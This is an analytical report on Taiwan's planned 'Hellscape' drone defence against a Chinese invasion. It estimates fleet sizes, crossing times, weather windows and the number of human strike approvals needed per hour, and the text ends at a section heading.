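# Can humans approve every strike in a drone defence of the Taiwan Strait? Targets, engagements and decisions per hour

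## The planned drone defence of Taiwan and the question of human approval

Hellscape is a plan to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by filling the Taiwan Strait with air, surface and underwater drones as the invasion fleet crosses. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces including its navy, would have to cross about 170 km (100 miles) of water. *Hellscape Taiwan*, by Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sketches how the battle might open. In its scenario, set in 2029, hundreds of Chinese warships have set out under cover of jamming. Some 80 km from Taiwan, underwater vehicles waiting on the seabed blow up against the troop transports. Hundreds of cheap attack drones then come in from every side, together with decoys, cruise missiles and drone boats.

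Someone on the defending side has to decide what each of those weapons may hit. An officer could look at a ship on a screen and approve or reject each strike. Or the officer could give approval once, for a stretch of sea and a number of hours, and let the weapons find ships themselves. Whether an officer can approve every strike depends partly on how many decisions the battle requires in an hour and how many a person can make in that time.

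### What an invasion involves

The PLA would have to complete several difficult steps in order, and the defence depends on disrupting that sequence. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, the full report behind the 2029 scenario, expect the war to begin in space and cyberspace, with attacks to blind satellites, cut networks and jam navigation. Thousands of air and missile strikes would then target aircraft, ships, missile launchers, radars and headquarters. They advise Taiwan not to exhaust its forces trying to stop this bombardment, but to have its small mobile units hide, survive and wait for the PLA's ships.

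During the crossing, the transports would travel among warships, supply vessels, decoys and militia craft, with fighters overhead and jammers running. Some of the militia boats would probably carry reflectors and false radio or heat sources, so that a small boat looks like a target worth a missile on sensors.

The big amphibious ships would stop short of the coast, flood the docks inside their hulls and float out landing craft and hovercraft in a set sequence, while helicopters took off from the ships' decks. The landing craft would then be exposed, because they carry only guns and light weapons and would be moving away from the warships that had protected them. They would run for the beach in small waves, since few Taiwanese beaches can take a large force, and sit still while they unload.

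One landing does not win the war either. The ships have to go back for more troops, and then keep bringing ammunition, fuel and food, in quantities far beyond what aircraft can carry. The PLA plans to requisition civilian vessels for this and is practising with them. Reuters (2026), in *Chinese Military Tests New Taiwan Landing Tactics in Coastal Drills*, described an exercise that November in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, in which crews linked civilian vessels into a floating bridge about 800 m long. A drone hunting for the invasion fleet will therefore encounter real merchant ships that are part of it.

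Because the invasion ships must cross repeatedly, the defenders need not sink many of them. A ship disabled early also misses every later trip. Pettyjohn and Campbell therefore consider a mission kill, damage that stops a ship from doing its task without sinking it, good enough. They think that disabling ships for several days could slow or even stall the invasion.

### From four rings to Hellscape

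Plans for a layered defence of Taiwan predate the drones. In 2009 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed "four rings" around the island. Long-range anti-ship missiles would thin the fleet, minefields would slow the remaining ships, mobile units with short-range missiles would hit the landing craft, and troops on shore would fire on the soldiers who landed. In 2017 Admiral Lee Hsi-min, then Taiwan's chief of the general staff, moved official strategy in this direction with the Overall Defense Concept. Under it the armed forces would aim to survive the first strike, defeat the fleet in coastal waters and stop the landing at the beach, instead of trying to destroy the enemy outright. Pettyjohn and Campbell, who recount this history, think Taiwan has carried out the concept halfheartedly, and point to the US$16 billion it is spending on eight submarines.

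Admiral John Aquilino, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, used the word "hellscape" at a conference in August 2023, according to Naval News' *Breaking Down the U.S. Navy's 'Hellscape' in Detail*. Some accounts credit it to his successor, Admiral Samuel Paparo, in June 2024. Responsible Statecraft (2023) quoted Aquilino as also saying at the conference: "Here's a metric for me: 1,000 targets for 24 hours." He was referring to targets, each of which may need many drones, though the magazine took him to mean 1,000 drones launched in a day. At the same conference the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to buy drones by the thousand. Aviation Week's *Invade Taiwan?* linked the programme's purpose directly to the hellscape idea.

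Paparo's remark is the best remembered. He told the Washington Post, as FlightGlobal reported, that he wanted to "turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape" and make the invaders miserable for a month, which would buy him time "for the rest of everything". So he saw the drones as an American force that would delay the invasion.

The CNAS report of February 2026 turned this into a Taiwanese plan. Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that American forces based off the island would need long-range drones, which cost more, so there would be fewer of them, while Taiwan can use short-range ones. The CNAS plan would also put many of the people approving strikes on an island under bombardment, with damaged networks and jammed radios, whereas in Paparo's version they could sit far from the fighting.

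### The four layers

Pettyjohn and Campbell keep RAND's idea of successive belts but put drones in all of them, and they want the attacks to intensify as the fleet gets closer.

| Distance from shore | What the PLA is doing | Main weapons against it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | Crossing in formation | Underwater drones, explosive or rocket-armed drone boats, long-range one-way attack drones, decoys, cruise missiles |
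| 40 to 5 km | Launching landing craft and steering them through mines | Sea mines laid by drones, medium-range attack drones in salvos of 15 to 20, loitering anti-aircraft missiles |
| Last 5 km | Running for the beach | First-person-view (FPV) drones, small drone bombers, laser-guided rockets, short-range anti-ship missiles |
| The beach | Unloading and clearing exits | Land mines, FPV drones, drone bombers, anti-tank missiles, ground robots with machine guns |

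The weapons differ in range and price, but for the question of approval what matters more is how each one gets its target.

In the outer layer, nobody picks a particular ship. The defenders would know roughly where the fleet is, how fast it is moving and on what heading, perhaps from a balloon over eastern Taiwan or from small underwater drones that send a short burst of data. That is enough to send weapons to the right area, where they use their own sensors to attack any ship they meet inside a "kill box", an area whose edges a person has set beforehand. An underwater drone might count ships and let the first few pass in case a better target follows, or compare a ship's sound or magnetic field with a stored pattern. Remote operators would need live tracks and long-range communications to pick destroyers over supply ships, and Pettyjohn and Campbell tell Taiwan not to count on either.

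Their stated reason for giving up individual target selection is jamming, not that people would have too many decisions to make. Adding staff would solve a shortage of approvers, but it would not restore a jammed radio link.

The middle layer combines sea mines, attack drones and loitering anti-aircraft missiles. Sea mines are the extreme case of early approval, because a person permits the attack by ordering the minefield, and the ship that sets off a mine may arrive days later. The attack drones are easier to control, at least in principle, because the mines force landing craft into slow, predictable lines and the drones have a shorter distance to fly. The loitering missiles circle a sector and use optical sensors to look for aircraft, which makes them something like a minefield in the air.

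Within 5 km, a person can see the target through the camera of an FPV drone and steer the drone by its video. Taiwan already has a drone for roughly this distance, the backpack-sized Mighty Hornet I. Kessler's *Can Taiwan Build Drones* gives its reported range under human guidance as eight to ten kilometres. Landing craft may carry jammers, so Pettyjohn and Campbell want these small drones to have terminal guidance, which lets them steer themselves in the last part of the flight. Ukrainian firms sell a simple form called pixel lock. The operator marks a target on the screen, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if the link breaks.

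Both the kill-box drone and the pixel-lock drone could be described as autonomous, and both can hit a ship without using a radio link. But a person chooses the specific ship a few seconds before a pixel-lock drone hits it, and chooses only the area of water where a kill-box drone may attack.

### Where Taiwan stands in late 2026

Taiwan has taken up the idea but has not adopted the CNAS report as a finished war plan. On 4 December *See the Drone 'Hellscape' That Taiwan Hopes Will Stop China* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) described a barrage of aerial, surface and underwater drones filling a ring around the island. Buckley and Chang Chien's *Taiwan Building Drones to Repel Any Future Chinese Invasion* (2026) reported that the armed forces had created a Littoral Combat Command, which combines drones with mobile missiles and artillery, and that the president had watched troops test two prototype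 attack drones in August. Taiwan is also working on drone swarms that fly autonomously, though their stated purpose is to counter Chinese harassment short of war. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms* reported that the swarms had finished simulated flights and were moving towards trials over the sea.

Taiwan's targets for buying drones have grown quickly. Kessler reports that Taiwan missed a target of 3,200 military drones by mid-2024, planned in October 2025 to have 48,750 by 2027, and raised the target to 200,000 in January 2026. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan* lists more than 1,000 drone boats in addition to the 200,000, and by August Buckley and Chang Chien put the goal at over 210,000 flying and seaborne drones. Taiwan's factories currently make far fewer drones than it plans to buy.

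The Cabinet and the legislature have disagreed over how much to spend on the drones. The Cabinet asked for a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (US$38.7 billion) over eight years. The legislature, where opposition parties hold the majority, capped it at NT$780 billion (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support*), and the version it passed in May left out Taiwanese-made drones. Funding began in August, when lawmakers approved the ordinary 2026 budget after a record delay of 266 days. That budget includes NT$63.4 billion in drone-related spending (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact*).

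Two weeks later the opposition passed its own drone act by 60 votes to 50. The act caps spending "in principle" at NT$240 billion (US$7.56 billion), according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026). That is more than the Cabinet had sought for drones in June, but Kessler notes that the legislature must authorise the money each year, so manufacturers cannot plan on it. The president promulgated the act on 11 September, according to Focus Taiwan's *President promulgates act to boost defense autonomy, drone industry* (2026). By then the Cabinet had requested a supplementary budget of NT$607.6 billion. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026) reports that this included NT$145.7 billion that opposition lawmakers had earlier rejected, to be spent on drones and a new air defence system.

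There are also doubts about the plan besides its cost. Modern War Institute's *Hellscape Defense in Taiwan* argues that Taiwan would have to acquire a huge new arsenal at the expense of its existing one to build a Hellscape. Pettyjohn herself told Buckley and Chang Chien that Taiwan risks focusing more on the technology than on the organisation and doctrine that must go with it. Who may approve an attack, and on what information, is a question of organisation and doctrine that ordering 200,000 drones does not settle.

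### Engagements, approvals and the loop

An *engagement* is one weapon committed against one target. An *approval* is a person's decision to permit an attack, and an *approver* is a person with the authority to make that decision. The approver may be someone other than the drone's pilot, since a conscript can be a good pilot without having the authority to open fire.

The *unit of approval* is what a single approval covers. It can be a weapon, a target, a *raid* (a group of weapons timed to arrive together) or an area for a set time. The choice greatly affects how many approvals are needed. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe a raid of 100 attack drones and 50 cruise missiles, which makes up to 150 engagements. Approving each weapon would take up to 150 decisions. If the weapons were aimed at 30 ships, a number assumed here for illustration, approving each target would take 30. Approving the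 whole raid would take one. Approving an area would also take one, which would cover every later raid into the same water until the time ran out.

*Pre-delegation* is permission given in advance for weapons or junior commanders to engage without further approval, within stated limits. A general pre-delegates by letting a lieutenant on the beach fire at any landing craft, or by opening a kill box to drones. In the lieutenant's case, a human still looks at each target.

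Two common terms describe the person's role during the attack itself. A weapon with a human *in the loop* cannot attack until a person approves, while one with a human *on the loop* will attack unless a person vetoes it. A veto requires a working link and enough time to use it. If jamming cuts the link to a drone in a kill box, the supervisor can no longer veto an attack, and the only remaining human control is the limits set before launch.

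This means "a human approved every strike" could be true of very different battles. It could describe an officer who examined 150 ships, or one who signed a single order in advance covering an area of sea. Whether people can keep up depends on what counts as one approval.

With the unit fixed, the demand follows from a short chain of quantities:

*Approvals per hour = targets × weapons per target ÷ engagements covered by each approval ÷ hours available*

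*Approvers needed = approvals per hour × minutes per approval ÷ 60*

Aquilino's published yardstick of a thousand targets in 24 hours works out to about 42 an hour. If each target needs one approval and each approval takes a minute, a single approver could just about do the work. If each target takes 15 weapons and each weapon needs its own approval, the rate rises to 625 an hour, enough to occupy eleven people without a break. Either workload seems possible for an army, but both rates are averages over a whole day. A plan built on raids arriving together, against landing craft that cross the last 5 km in about ten minutes, would produce a peak rate far above the average.

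## How many ships and craft the defence must stop

Published figures give only a rough idea of how many targets the defence would face. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, the PLA's navy has more than 140 major surface combatants (large warships), and its amphibious ships can land 19,000 soldiers and their equipment in one trip. Neither figure gives the number of vessels that would cross the strait, because the warships are spread along the whole Chinese coast and the soldiers could sail in a few dozen big ships or several hundred small ones.

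### The navy's own ships

Pettyjohn and Campbell took the lift figure, the older of the two, from Conor Kennedy's chapter on sealift in *Crossing the Strait*, a 2022 collection from NDU Press. *China Can Send 300 Thousand Troops to Taiwan Within 10 Days*, from the Ukrainian defence site Militarnyi, gives a slightly higher estimate of 21,000 for the first wave. Both numbers are small for an invasion. The Allies landed about 133,000 troops by sea on the first day in Normandy, seven times what the PLA's landing ships could carry at once.

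The number of ships depends on how many troops each one carries. At an assumed average of 500, the 19,000 troops fill 38 ships. An average of 800 would lower that to 24, and an average of 300 would raise it to 63. The calculations below use 40 ships.

That number could go out of date quickly. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that China would build amphibious ships faster before or during a war. It notes that the US Navy had no amphibious ships in commission in December 1941, nineteen months before American troops landed in Sicily.

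If each of the 40 ships launches an average of three landing craft or hovercraft, which is also an assumption, that adds 120 craft. That figure may be too high. Pettyjohn and Campbell call the shortage of landing craft a major weakness. The Diplomat's *Chinese Amphibious Warfare* (2024), on a Naval War College volume about such a landing, reports the analyst John Culver's view that China has not yet built enough of the smaller amphibious vessels, let alone trained with them.

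The launch also gives the defence more targets, even though no new ships have joined the fleet. A transport 60 km out is one target, but by 20 km from the beach its troops are in three craft, and the transport is still worth hitting because it has to go back for more troops.

As for escorts, the figure of 140 warships comes from the Pentagon's 2024 report on China. The next edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), describes where the navy bases its flotillas. The Eastern Theatre Command would fight the war over Taiwan, and the Southern Theatre Command would support it. Together they have four of the navy's six destroyer flotillas, seven of its nine frigate flotillas and both of its landing ship flotillas. If the warship flotillas are all about the same size, the two commands have roughly 100 of the 140 warships.

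Some of those would be in dock, and others would be east of Taiwan watching for the Americans. If half of them, 50, escorted the crossing, that would still be far more than China has put around the island in its exercises. According to the same Pentagon report, the PLA sent about 20 navy ships and seven coast guard ships in May 2024, and 14 navy ships and 12 coast guard ships that October.

### Ferries, barges and fishing boats

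Civilian ships would provide much of the missing lift. Militarnyi reports that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) tracked about 30 commercial ferries during PLA exercises in 2022. It also cites an estimate that landing ships and requisitioned civilian vessels together could move 300,000 troops in ten days.

The number of civilian ships needed can be worked out from that estimate. If the PLA's landing ships make a round trip every two days without losses, which is its best case, they can carry 105,000 troops across in five trips of 21,000. Civilian vessels must then carry the other 195,000 of the 300,000 troops, or 39,000 per trip. That takes about 40 large ferries and cargo ships if each carries 1,000 troops, which is not many more than the alliance has already watched practising, or 390 if each carries 100.

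Large ferries need somewhere to unload. The PLA is building bridge barges that can serve as an artificial harbour, like the Mulberry harbours off Normandy, but Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that the PLA must first hold the beach and the ground around it. Until then, the barges and the ships queuing for them would be easy targets. The barges are especially valuable targets because wrecking one can delay every ship due to unload across it. Ten barges is a guess, but an error of five either way would hardly change the total.

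Militia and fishing boats are much harder to count. Some would screen the transports or carry equipment to confuse sensors, and some might carry soldiers. The main disagreement about what an invasion fleet would look like is whether enough of these boats would carry soldiers to matter.

### Forty ships or a thousand boats

In the more conventional view, the battle depends on the big amphibious ships, which carry the armoured vehicles and the landing craft. China has only a few dozen of these ships and could not replace them during the war. If the defence stops them, the other vessels can bring over too little to matter.

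Lyle Goldstein (2025) disagrees in *Target Taiwan*, a paper for the think tank Defense Priorities. He argues that the first troops ashore would be infantry with little heavy armour, supported by missiles, drones and aircraft. Taiwan is mostly city and mountain, so he thinks the PLA can plan for an infantry fight, at least at the start. Soldiers on foot don't need a ship with a ramp or a flooded dock, so they can land from small boats and all kinds of civilian transports, or across improvised docks. Troops arriving by helicopter and parachute would seize beaches, small ports and landing strips ahead of them. He expects a landing on the scale of Normandy but much more dispersed.

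Using small boats would greatly increase the number of targets. At 50 troops per boat, the navy's 19,000 troops would need 380 boats instead of 38 ships. If a further 40,000 infantry came with the conventional fleet, they would need 800 more boats. These loads are assumptions and do not come from Goldstein's paper. There is a precedent for a fleet of that size, since more than 800 vessels took part in the evacuation of Dunkirk in 1940. The Diplomat compares the number of ships in a Taiwan operation with that evacuation.

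Each boat carries fewer soldiers, so stopping half of the 19,000 takes 190 hits on small boats, compared with 19 on big ships, though a boat needs a much smaller warhead. Goldstein accepts that such boats sink easily when hit, so his case depends on China being willing to lose a great many soldiers and on enough surprise that Taiwan has not finished mining its harbours or calling up its reserves. He acknowledges that if the PLA thought it needed more tanks to hold a beachhead, it could not use so many kinds of vessel, and Taiwan would have a better chance of sinking much of the fleet.

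The best evidence against him is about supplies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, published a set of wargames of the invasion in *Wargaming a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023). The report cites Gallipoli, where the British landed only 300 to 400 tons a day in the First World War, about a fiftieth of what the PLA could unload at first in the report's model. The British had enough boats but could not unload them quickly on an open beach. Cancian and colleagues conclude that China's large civilian fleet would be of limited use until China captured a port.

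This argument works well for ammunition and fuel but less well for soldiers, who can climb out and wade ashore. So whether Taiwan has to treat every fishing boat as a target depends on whether its army can contain lightly armed infantry who have landed and are running short of supplies. If it can, the defence can let many of the boats through and save its weapons for the ships that would resupply those troops. Goldstein doubts that the army can contain them. He assumes that the United States stays out, and he thinks that once the PLA has a foothold, the rest of the conquest is almost certain to follow.

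The targets are also in different places in the two pictures. Big ships are most valuable as targets far from shore, before they launch anything, and the CNAS plan has no one choosing individual ships there. Small boats must cross the last few kilometres in sight of the shore, where a soldier can see each one but has only minutes to act.

### How many have to be stopped

Because the PLA's ships must cross several times, what each one is worth to the invasion depends on how many deliveries it has left:

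*Deliveries lost = ships stopped × deliveries each had still to make*

If the plan calls for the 40 amphibious ships to make five crossings each, they would carry 200 shiploads. Sinking 20 ships on their way in for the first time would prevent 100 of those shiploads, while sinking the same 20 on their way in for the fifth time would prevent only 20. Spreading the losses evenly over the campaign would prevent a number in between. To prevent 100 shiploads at a constant loss rate, the defence would have to sink 22% of the remaining ships on every crossing, for a total of 28 ships instead of 20.

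Sinking ships early is worth much more than sinking them later, so Taiwan has a strong reason to focus its attacks on the first crossing. This concentrates the targets, and any decisions about them, in the first hours of the battle.

A mission kill is worth somewhat less than a sinking. Suppose a damaged transport turns back with its troops still aboard and spends four days under repair, while the others cross every two days. It loses three of its five deliveries, the one it was making and the next two, and the defence has to stop it again when it returns. A defence that relies on mission kills may therefore face more targets over a week than the fleet has ships.

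The CSIS wargames are the best published evidence on how many losses would defeat an invasion. The think tank ran the game 24 times, and Cancian and Heginbotham report in *The First Battle of the Next War* that the United States, Taiwan and Japan together defeated the invasion in most scenarios. In each of the three games that used only the assumptions the designers thought most likely, China lost at least 90% of its amphibious fleet. In two of these, the troops ashore ran out of supplies within ten days and could not take a major city. In the third, the PLA captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept it from using the port, and its position was hopeless by the 21st day.

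Naval News' *CSIS Wargame* puts China's other losses at sea at 52 major surface warships. Losing 90% of a fleet of 40 amphibious ships would add 36, for a total of about 88. Over three weeks that is roughly four ships a day, far fewer than Admiral Aquilino's thousand targets in 24 hours.

Taiwan may not have to reach exactly 88. The players destroyed 90% of the amphibious fleet, but the invasion might have failed with fewer losses. Heavier losses might also not have been enough to stop it. Cancian and colleagues describe stalemates in which China lost its entire amphibious fleet but already had troops securely ashore, holding damaged ports and airfields that it might still repair. In their optimistic scenarios the fleet was gone within a week, while in the pessimistic ones it might last to the end of the month, by which time it could have delivered a good part of the army.

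The other problem is that the defence in these games depended on American forces. According to Cancian and colleagues, it could succeed only if the United States joined within days, flew from bases in Japan and had enough long-range air-launched anti-ship missiles. Taiwan's own navy and air force were almost irrelevant, since Chinese missiles destroyed most of them in the first few days. Matthew Cancian, one of the game's designers, agreed in correspondence quoted by War on the Rocks that the PLA could probably take Taiwan if the United States stayed out. The CNAS plan is meant to work without American forces. The games are still a fair guide to how much of the fleet must be stopped, but they provide very little evidence on whether drones launched from Taiwan could stop it.

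### Decoys and clutter

An approver, or a drone's sensor, will also meet many things that aren't worth attacking. Wang, Bernardo and colleagues (2026) find in *China Is Rehearsing More Than Amphibious Landings* that the PLA has used recent exercises to practise concealing a large amphibious force, as well as moving and supplying it. The tricks that Pettyjohn and Campbell expect militia boats to use come from Lonnie Henley's chapter in the Naval War College volume. The simplest is the corner reflector, a set of metal plates that reflects a radar signal straight back to its source.

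This is a particular problem for the CNAS plan. Most Ukrainian drones that steer themselves use cameras and image-recognition software. Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that this would work over open water, and suggest small radar seekers that lock on to any ship. Corner reflectors are designed to fool such seekers. A disabled transport can cause a similar problem, because it stays afloat and visible on radar long after it is no longer worth hitting.

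The effect of a decoy depends on whether a person or the weapon chooses the targets. If a person checks each object before an attack, even a correctly rejected decoy takes up their time, so there will be more judgements than approvals. If the weapons attack whatever they find inside a kill box, a decoy takes up no one's time but may use up a drone. Under the CNAS plan, the defence accepts that decoys may use up drones in the outer layer, along with some risk to neutral ships.

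The defence also needs more hits if it cannot tell the amphibious ships from other vessels. Before they launch their landing craft, the fleet has 180 vessels: the 40 amphibious ships, 50 escorts, 40 ferries and cargo ships and 10 barges assumed so far, plus 40 militia boats, which are a further assumption. A defence that can recognise the amphibious ships needs 20 hits to stop half of them, while one that strikes at random needs 90, or half the fleet, and more if there are decoys.

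### Three target counts

The low count below therefore depends as much on the defence having good information as on the invasion being small. It assumes that Taiwan can find the amphibious ships among everything around them and stop them before they launch, which Pettyjohn and Campbell advise Taiwan not to rely on. In the middle case, the defence attacks every PLA vessel in a conventional invasion fleet. The high case adds Goldstein's infantry in small craft, a stronger escort and more militia boats.

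All three cover vessels in the first crossing and leave out aircraft. These sources contain no figure for the number of decoys, so the table assumes one, three and five for each large amphibious ship. The last column separates published figures from assumptions and calculations.

| | Low | Middle | High | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large amphibious ships | 40 | 40 | 40 | Calculated from published lift of 19,000 troops; 500 per ship assumed |
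| Landing craft and hovercraft | 0 | 120 | 120 | Assumed: three per amphibious ship; none launched in the low case |
| Escorts | 0 | 50 | 100 | Calculated from 140 published warships and their flotillas; share taking part assumed |
| Ferries and cargo ships | 0 | 40 | 40 | Calculated from published estimate of 300,000 troops in ten days; 1,000 per ship and two-day trips assumed |
| Landing barges | 0 | 10 | 10 | Assumed |
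| Militia boats | 0 | 40 | 100 | Assumed |
| Small craft carrying infantry | 0 | 0 | 800 | Assumed: 40,000 troops, 50 per craft |
| **Targets** | **40** | **300** | **1,210** | Calculated |
| Targets to stop, if half is enough | 20 | 150 | 605 | Calculated; share assumed |
| Targets to stop, if it takes 90% | 36 | 270 | 1,089 | Calculated; share from amphibious losses in the CSIS games |
| PLA vessels present but not targeted | 140 | 0 | 0 | Calculated: the middle-case fleet before launch, less the 40 targets |
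| Decoys | 40 | 120 | 200 | Assumed |
| Neutral ships | 20 | 20 | 20 | Assumed |
| **Objects to judge** | **240** | **440** | **1,430** | Calculated: targets plus the three rows above |

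## How much time the crossing and the weather allow

In the middle case, the defence has 300 vessels to attack. How heavy a load that is depends on how long the vessels stay within reach.

Discussions of an invasion often mix up four lengths of time: the season in which the PLA could sail, the run of calm days it would need, the hours a ship takes to cross, and the minutes a landing craft takes on its final run to the beach. Only the crossing time and the final run time determine how many targets the defence faces per hour. The season and the run of calm days affect when the battle happens, how many crossings the PLA can make, and whether the drones can fly.

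### The season

According to War on the Rocks' *A Strait Too Far* (2023), the security analyst Ian Easton identifies two periods when the weather suits an invasion, March to May and September to October. Cheshire (2021), in *Taiwan Invasion Unlikely For Now*, also attributes a total of five months to him. The popular claim reduces these five months to two. The John Quincy Adams Society (2026), an American foreign-policy group, names April and October as the most suitable.

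Wind records provide an independent check. *Operational Weather Windows for Offshore Wind in the Taiwan Strait* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts calm spells at one point in the strait from 1960 to 2024. It defines a spell as 12 hours in a row with winds below 12 metres per second (43 km/h), measured 100 m above the sea. An average month from April to September had more than 40 of these spells, over twice the winter figure. Forty spells add up to 480 hours, or two thirds of a 30-day month.

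October falls outside that calmer half of the year and is probably windier than the counts suggest. These counts come from a computer reconstruction of past weather, which the supplement to *Operational Weather Windows for Offshore Wind in the Taiwan Strait* (2026) compares with more detailed Taiwanese data. The reconstruction shows about six too many calm spells in October and nearly eight too many in November, but fewer than three too many in summer. On wind alone, June to August is the best time to cross.

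Typhoons could interrupt a summer invasion. *Impacts of offshore wind farms on the atmospheric environment over Taiwan Strait* reports an average of 4.8 typhoons a year between 1979 and 2016. *Long Short-Term Memory Networks' Application on Typhoon Wave Prediction* reports that they come in summer and autumn and raise enormous waves as they near the coast. Easton's autumn window is therefore exposed to them too. Assuming each typhoon stopped shipping for four days, the PLA would lose about 19 days a year. That would be a serious risk to an army waiting for its second delivery of ammunition, but it would leave most of the summer usable.

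Some analysts expect a summer invasion. In *Island Blitz*, a scenario from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), Chinese planners choose summer because the tides are most favourable and the conscripts are most ready. The PLA also does much of its sealift training then. In *Beyond Chinese Ferry Tales*, Dahm (2024) found that civilian ships spent 812 ship-days supporting the PLA in 2023, 611 of them between July and September. The timing of these exercises is weak evidence about when China would attack, because it follows the PLA's yearly training cycle.

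Grant Newsham, a retired US Marine officer writing in Asia Times, rejects the two-window claim. He quotes a Taiwanese oceanographer who pointed out that the ferries across the strait run all year. But a ferry ties up in a harbour, while a landing craft has to leave its mother ship in open water and run onto a beach. The ferries show that big ships can cross in winter, but they are weak evidence that troops could land then.

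The season therefore seems to run from about March to October, with the best weather in the middle. The defence would need approvers ready for about eight months of the year, possibly at very short notice. Goldstein thinks China could hide its preparations well enough that Taiwan would have hours, not days, of warning before the first missiles.

### The run of calm days

Newsham gives a better example when he writes that Eisenhower needed only 72 hours of decent weather to cross the English Channel in June 1944. An invader needs one calm spell that it can forecast, and a generally rough month may still contain one.

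How calm the sea must be depends more on the small craft and the unloading equipment than on the big ships. None of these sources gives a wave limit for Chinese landing craft. The supplement to the wind study lists limits of 1 to 2.2 m for the boats that carry crews out to wind turbines. The Maritime Executive's *China's "Invasion Barges" Spotted in Beach Logistics Exercise* describes the US military's floating pier, used off Gaza, as fragile above sea state 3 (waves of about 1.25 m). China's landing barges stand on legs that lift them clear of the water, so waves should affect them less. A limit somewhere between 1 and 2 m seems a fair assumption for the landing as a whole.

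The PLA has not shown that it can do better than that. Wang and colleagues, who studied its landing exercises, note that the large one in August 2025 took place in fairly calm seas. They doubt that commanders would risk people and equipment in rough water just for practice, so the next exercises may not show this either.

Three calm days might be enough for two deliveries. In one of the 2023 drills that Dahm describes, eight civilian ships made two round trips in three days, though they were sailing between Chinese ports and were not under fire. Five crossings at the two-day interval assumed earlier would take ten days. If each 12-hour period had a two-thirds chance of being calm, as in the summer counts, and the periods were independent, three calm days (six periods in a row) would occur about 9% of the time, and ten calm days (twenty in a row) almost never. Calm weather tends to persist,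 so the real chances are higher, but ten calm days are still much less likely than three. The PLA can wait for calm weather before its first crossing but will have to make the later ones in whatever weather follows.

A short forecast also gives the PLA a reason to hurry, which would put more ships in the strait at once. Tides can also concentrate the traffic, on a smaller scale. High water comes about every twelve and a half hours, and at low tide on a flat shore a landing craft runs aground far from dry land. Wang and colleagues mention mudflats among the obstacles on Taiwan's west coast. If the PLA brings its landing craft in around high water, they arrive closer together than if the landings were spread across the day.

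### The hours of the crossing

The time a ship takes to cross is simple to calculate:

*Time = distance ÷ speed*

Pettyjohn and Campbell assume that most landing vessels travel at 15 knots, or 27.8 km/h. At that speed, the 170 km crossing takes 6.1 hours. The fleet sails for more than three hours before it reaches the outer layer of the defence, 80 km from Taiwan. It then takes 1.4 hours to cross that layer, which is 40 km deep, and 1.3 hours to cross the middle layer, which is 35 km deep.

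The calculation also assumes that the whole fleet travels at 15 knots, which may be too fast. A convoy moves at the speed of its slowest vessel, and one that includes barges and fishing boats might manage only 10 knots. The full crossing would then take 9.2 hours, including 2.2 hours in the outer layer.

The times above are minimums, because the fleet may also stop on the way. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect it to mass in the outer layer, and most of the big amphibious ships to halt deep in the middle layer to launch. If the 180 vessels of the middle-case fleet sailed straight through the outer layer together, they would pass through at a rate of 125 an hour. A six-hour wait there would reduce the average to 24 an hour.

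The defence has more time when ships wait, but its work may still come in bursts. Taiwan would bunch its attacks so that its weapons arrive together and overwhelm the ships' defences. Far from shore, the defender therefore largely chooses when the busiest minutes come, and an approver can do much of the work before launch.

However, a decision made before launch goes out of date during the flight. At an assumed 180 km/h, an attack drone takes 27 minutes to fly 80 km, and a ship moving at 15 knots covers 12 km in that time. If jamming blocks updates to the drone, it has to find the ship again or find another one.

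### The minutes of a landing wave

Close to the beach, the time available to approve strikes depends on how fast the PLA's craft travel. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect landing craft to come in waves of about 20. At 15 knots, a landing craft covers the last 5 km in 10.8 minutes. A hovercraft at its top speed of 60 knots takes 2.7 minutes. Roth (2025) reports in *PLA Modernizing Amphibious Combined Arms Brigades for Joint Island Landing Campaign* that the PLA is also investing heavily in amphibious armoured vehicles that move fast through the water. At an assumed 40 km/h, such a vehicle would cover 5 km in 7.5 minutes.

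Nearly all of this time is available for finding a target and deciding what to do about it. Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that a Hellfire missile flies 5 km in about 11 seconds. An FPV drone at 150 km/h needs two minutes to cover the same distance.

The number of beaches matters as much as the speed. The middle case has 120 landing craft and hovercraft, enough for six waves of 20. If all six waves used one beach, each starting the last 5 km as the one before it landed, they would take at least 65 minutes at 15 knots, a rate of about 110 craft an hour. If the waves went to six different beaches at the same time, all 120 craft would cover the last 5 km in the same 11 minutes, a rate of about 670 an hour for that short period.

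The PLA is practising for something closer to the second case. Wang and colleagues found that the August 2025 exercise stretched over about 360 km of coast, roughly the distance from Taipei to Kaohsiung, and that ferries launched and recovered amphibious vehicles at several separate bays. Six beaches would have six sets of defenders, each facing 20 craft in 11 minutes, but a single headquarters that had to approve every attack would have to deal with all 120.

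The ten minutes also depend on how far the defenders can see. The 5 km figure is roughly the distance to the horizon for a person standing at sea level. From the top of a 30 m building, the horizon is nearly 20 km away, so a watcher there has 42 minutes on a clear day instead of 11. In haze or rain that cuts visibility to 2 km, the watcher has about four minutes.

### What the weather does to the drones

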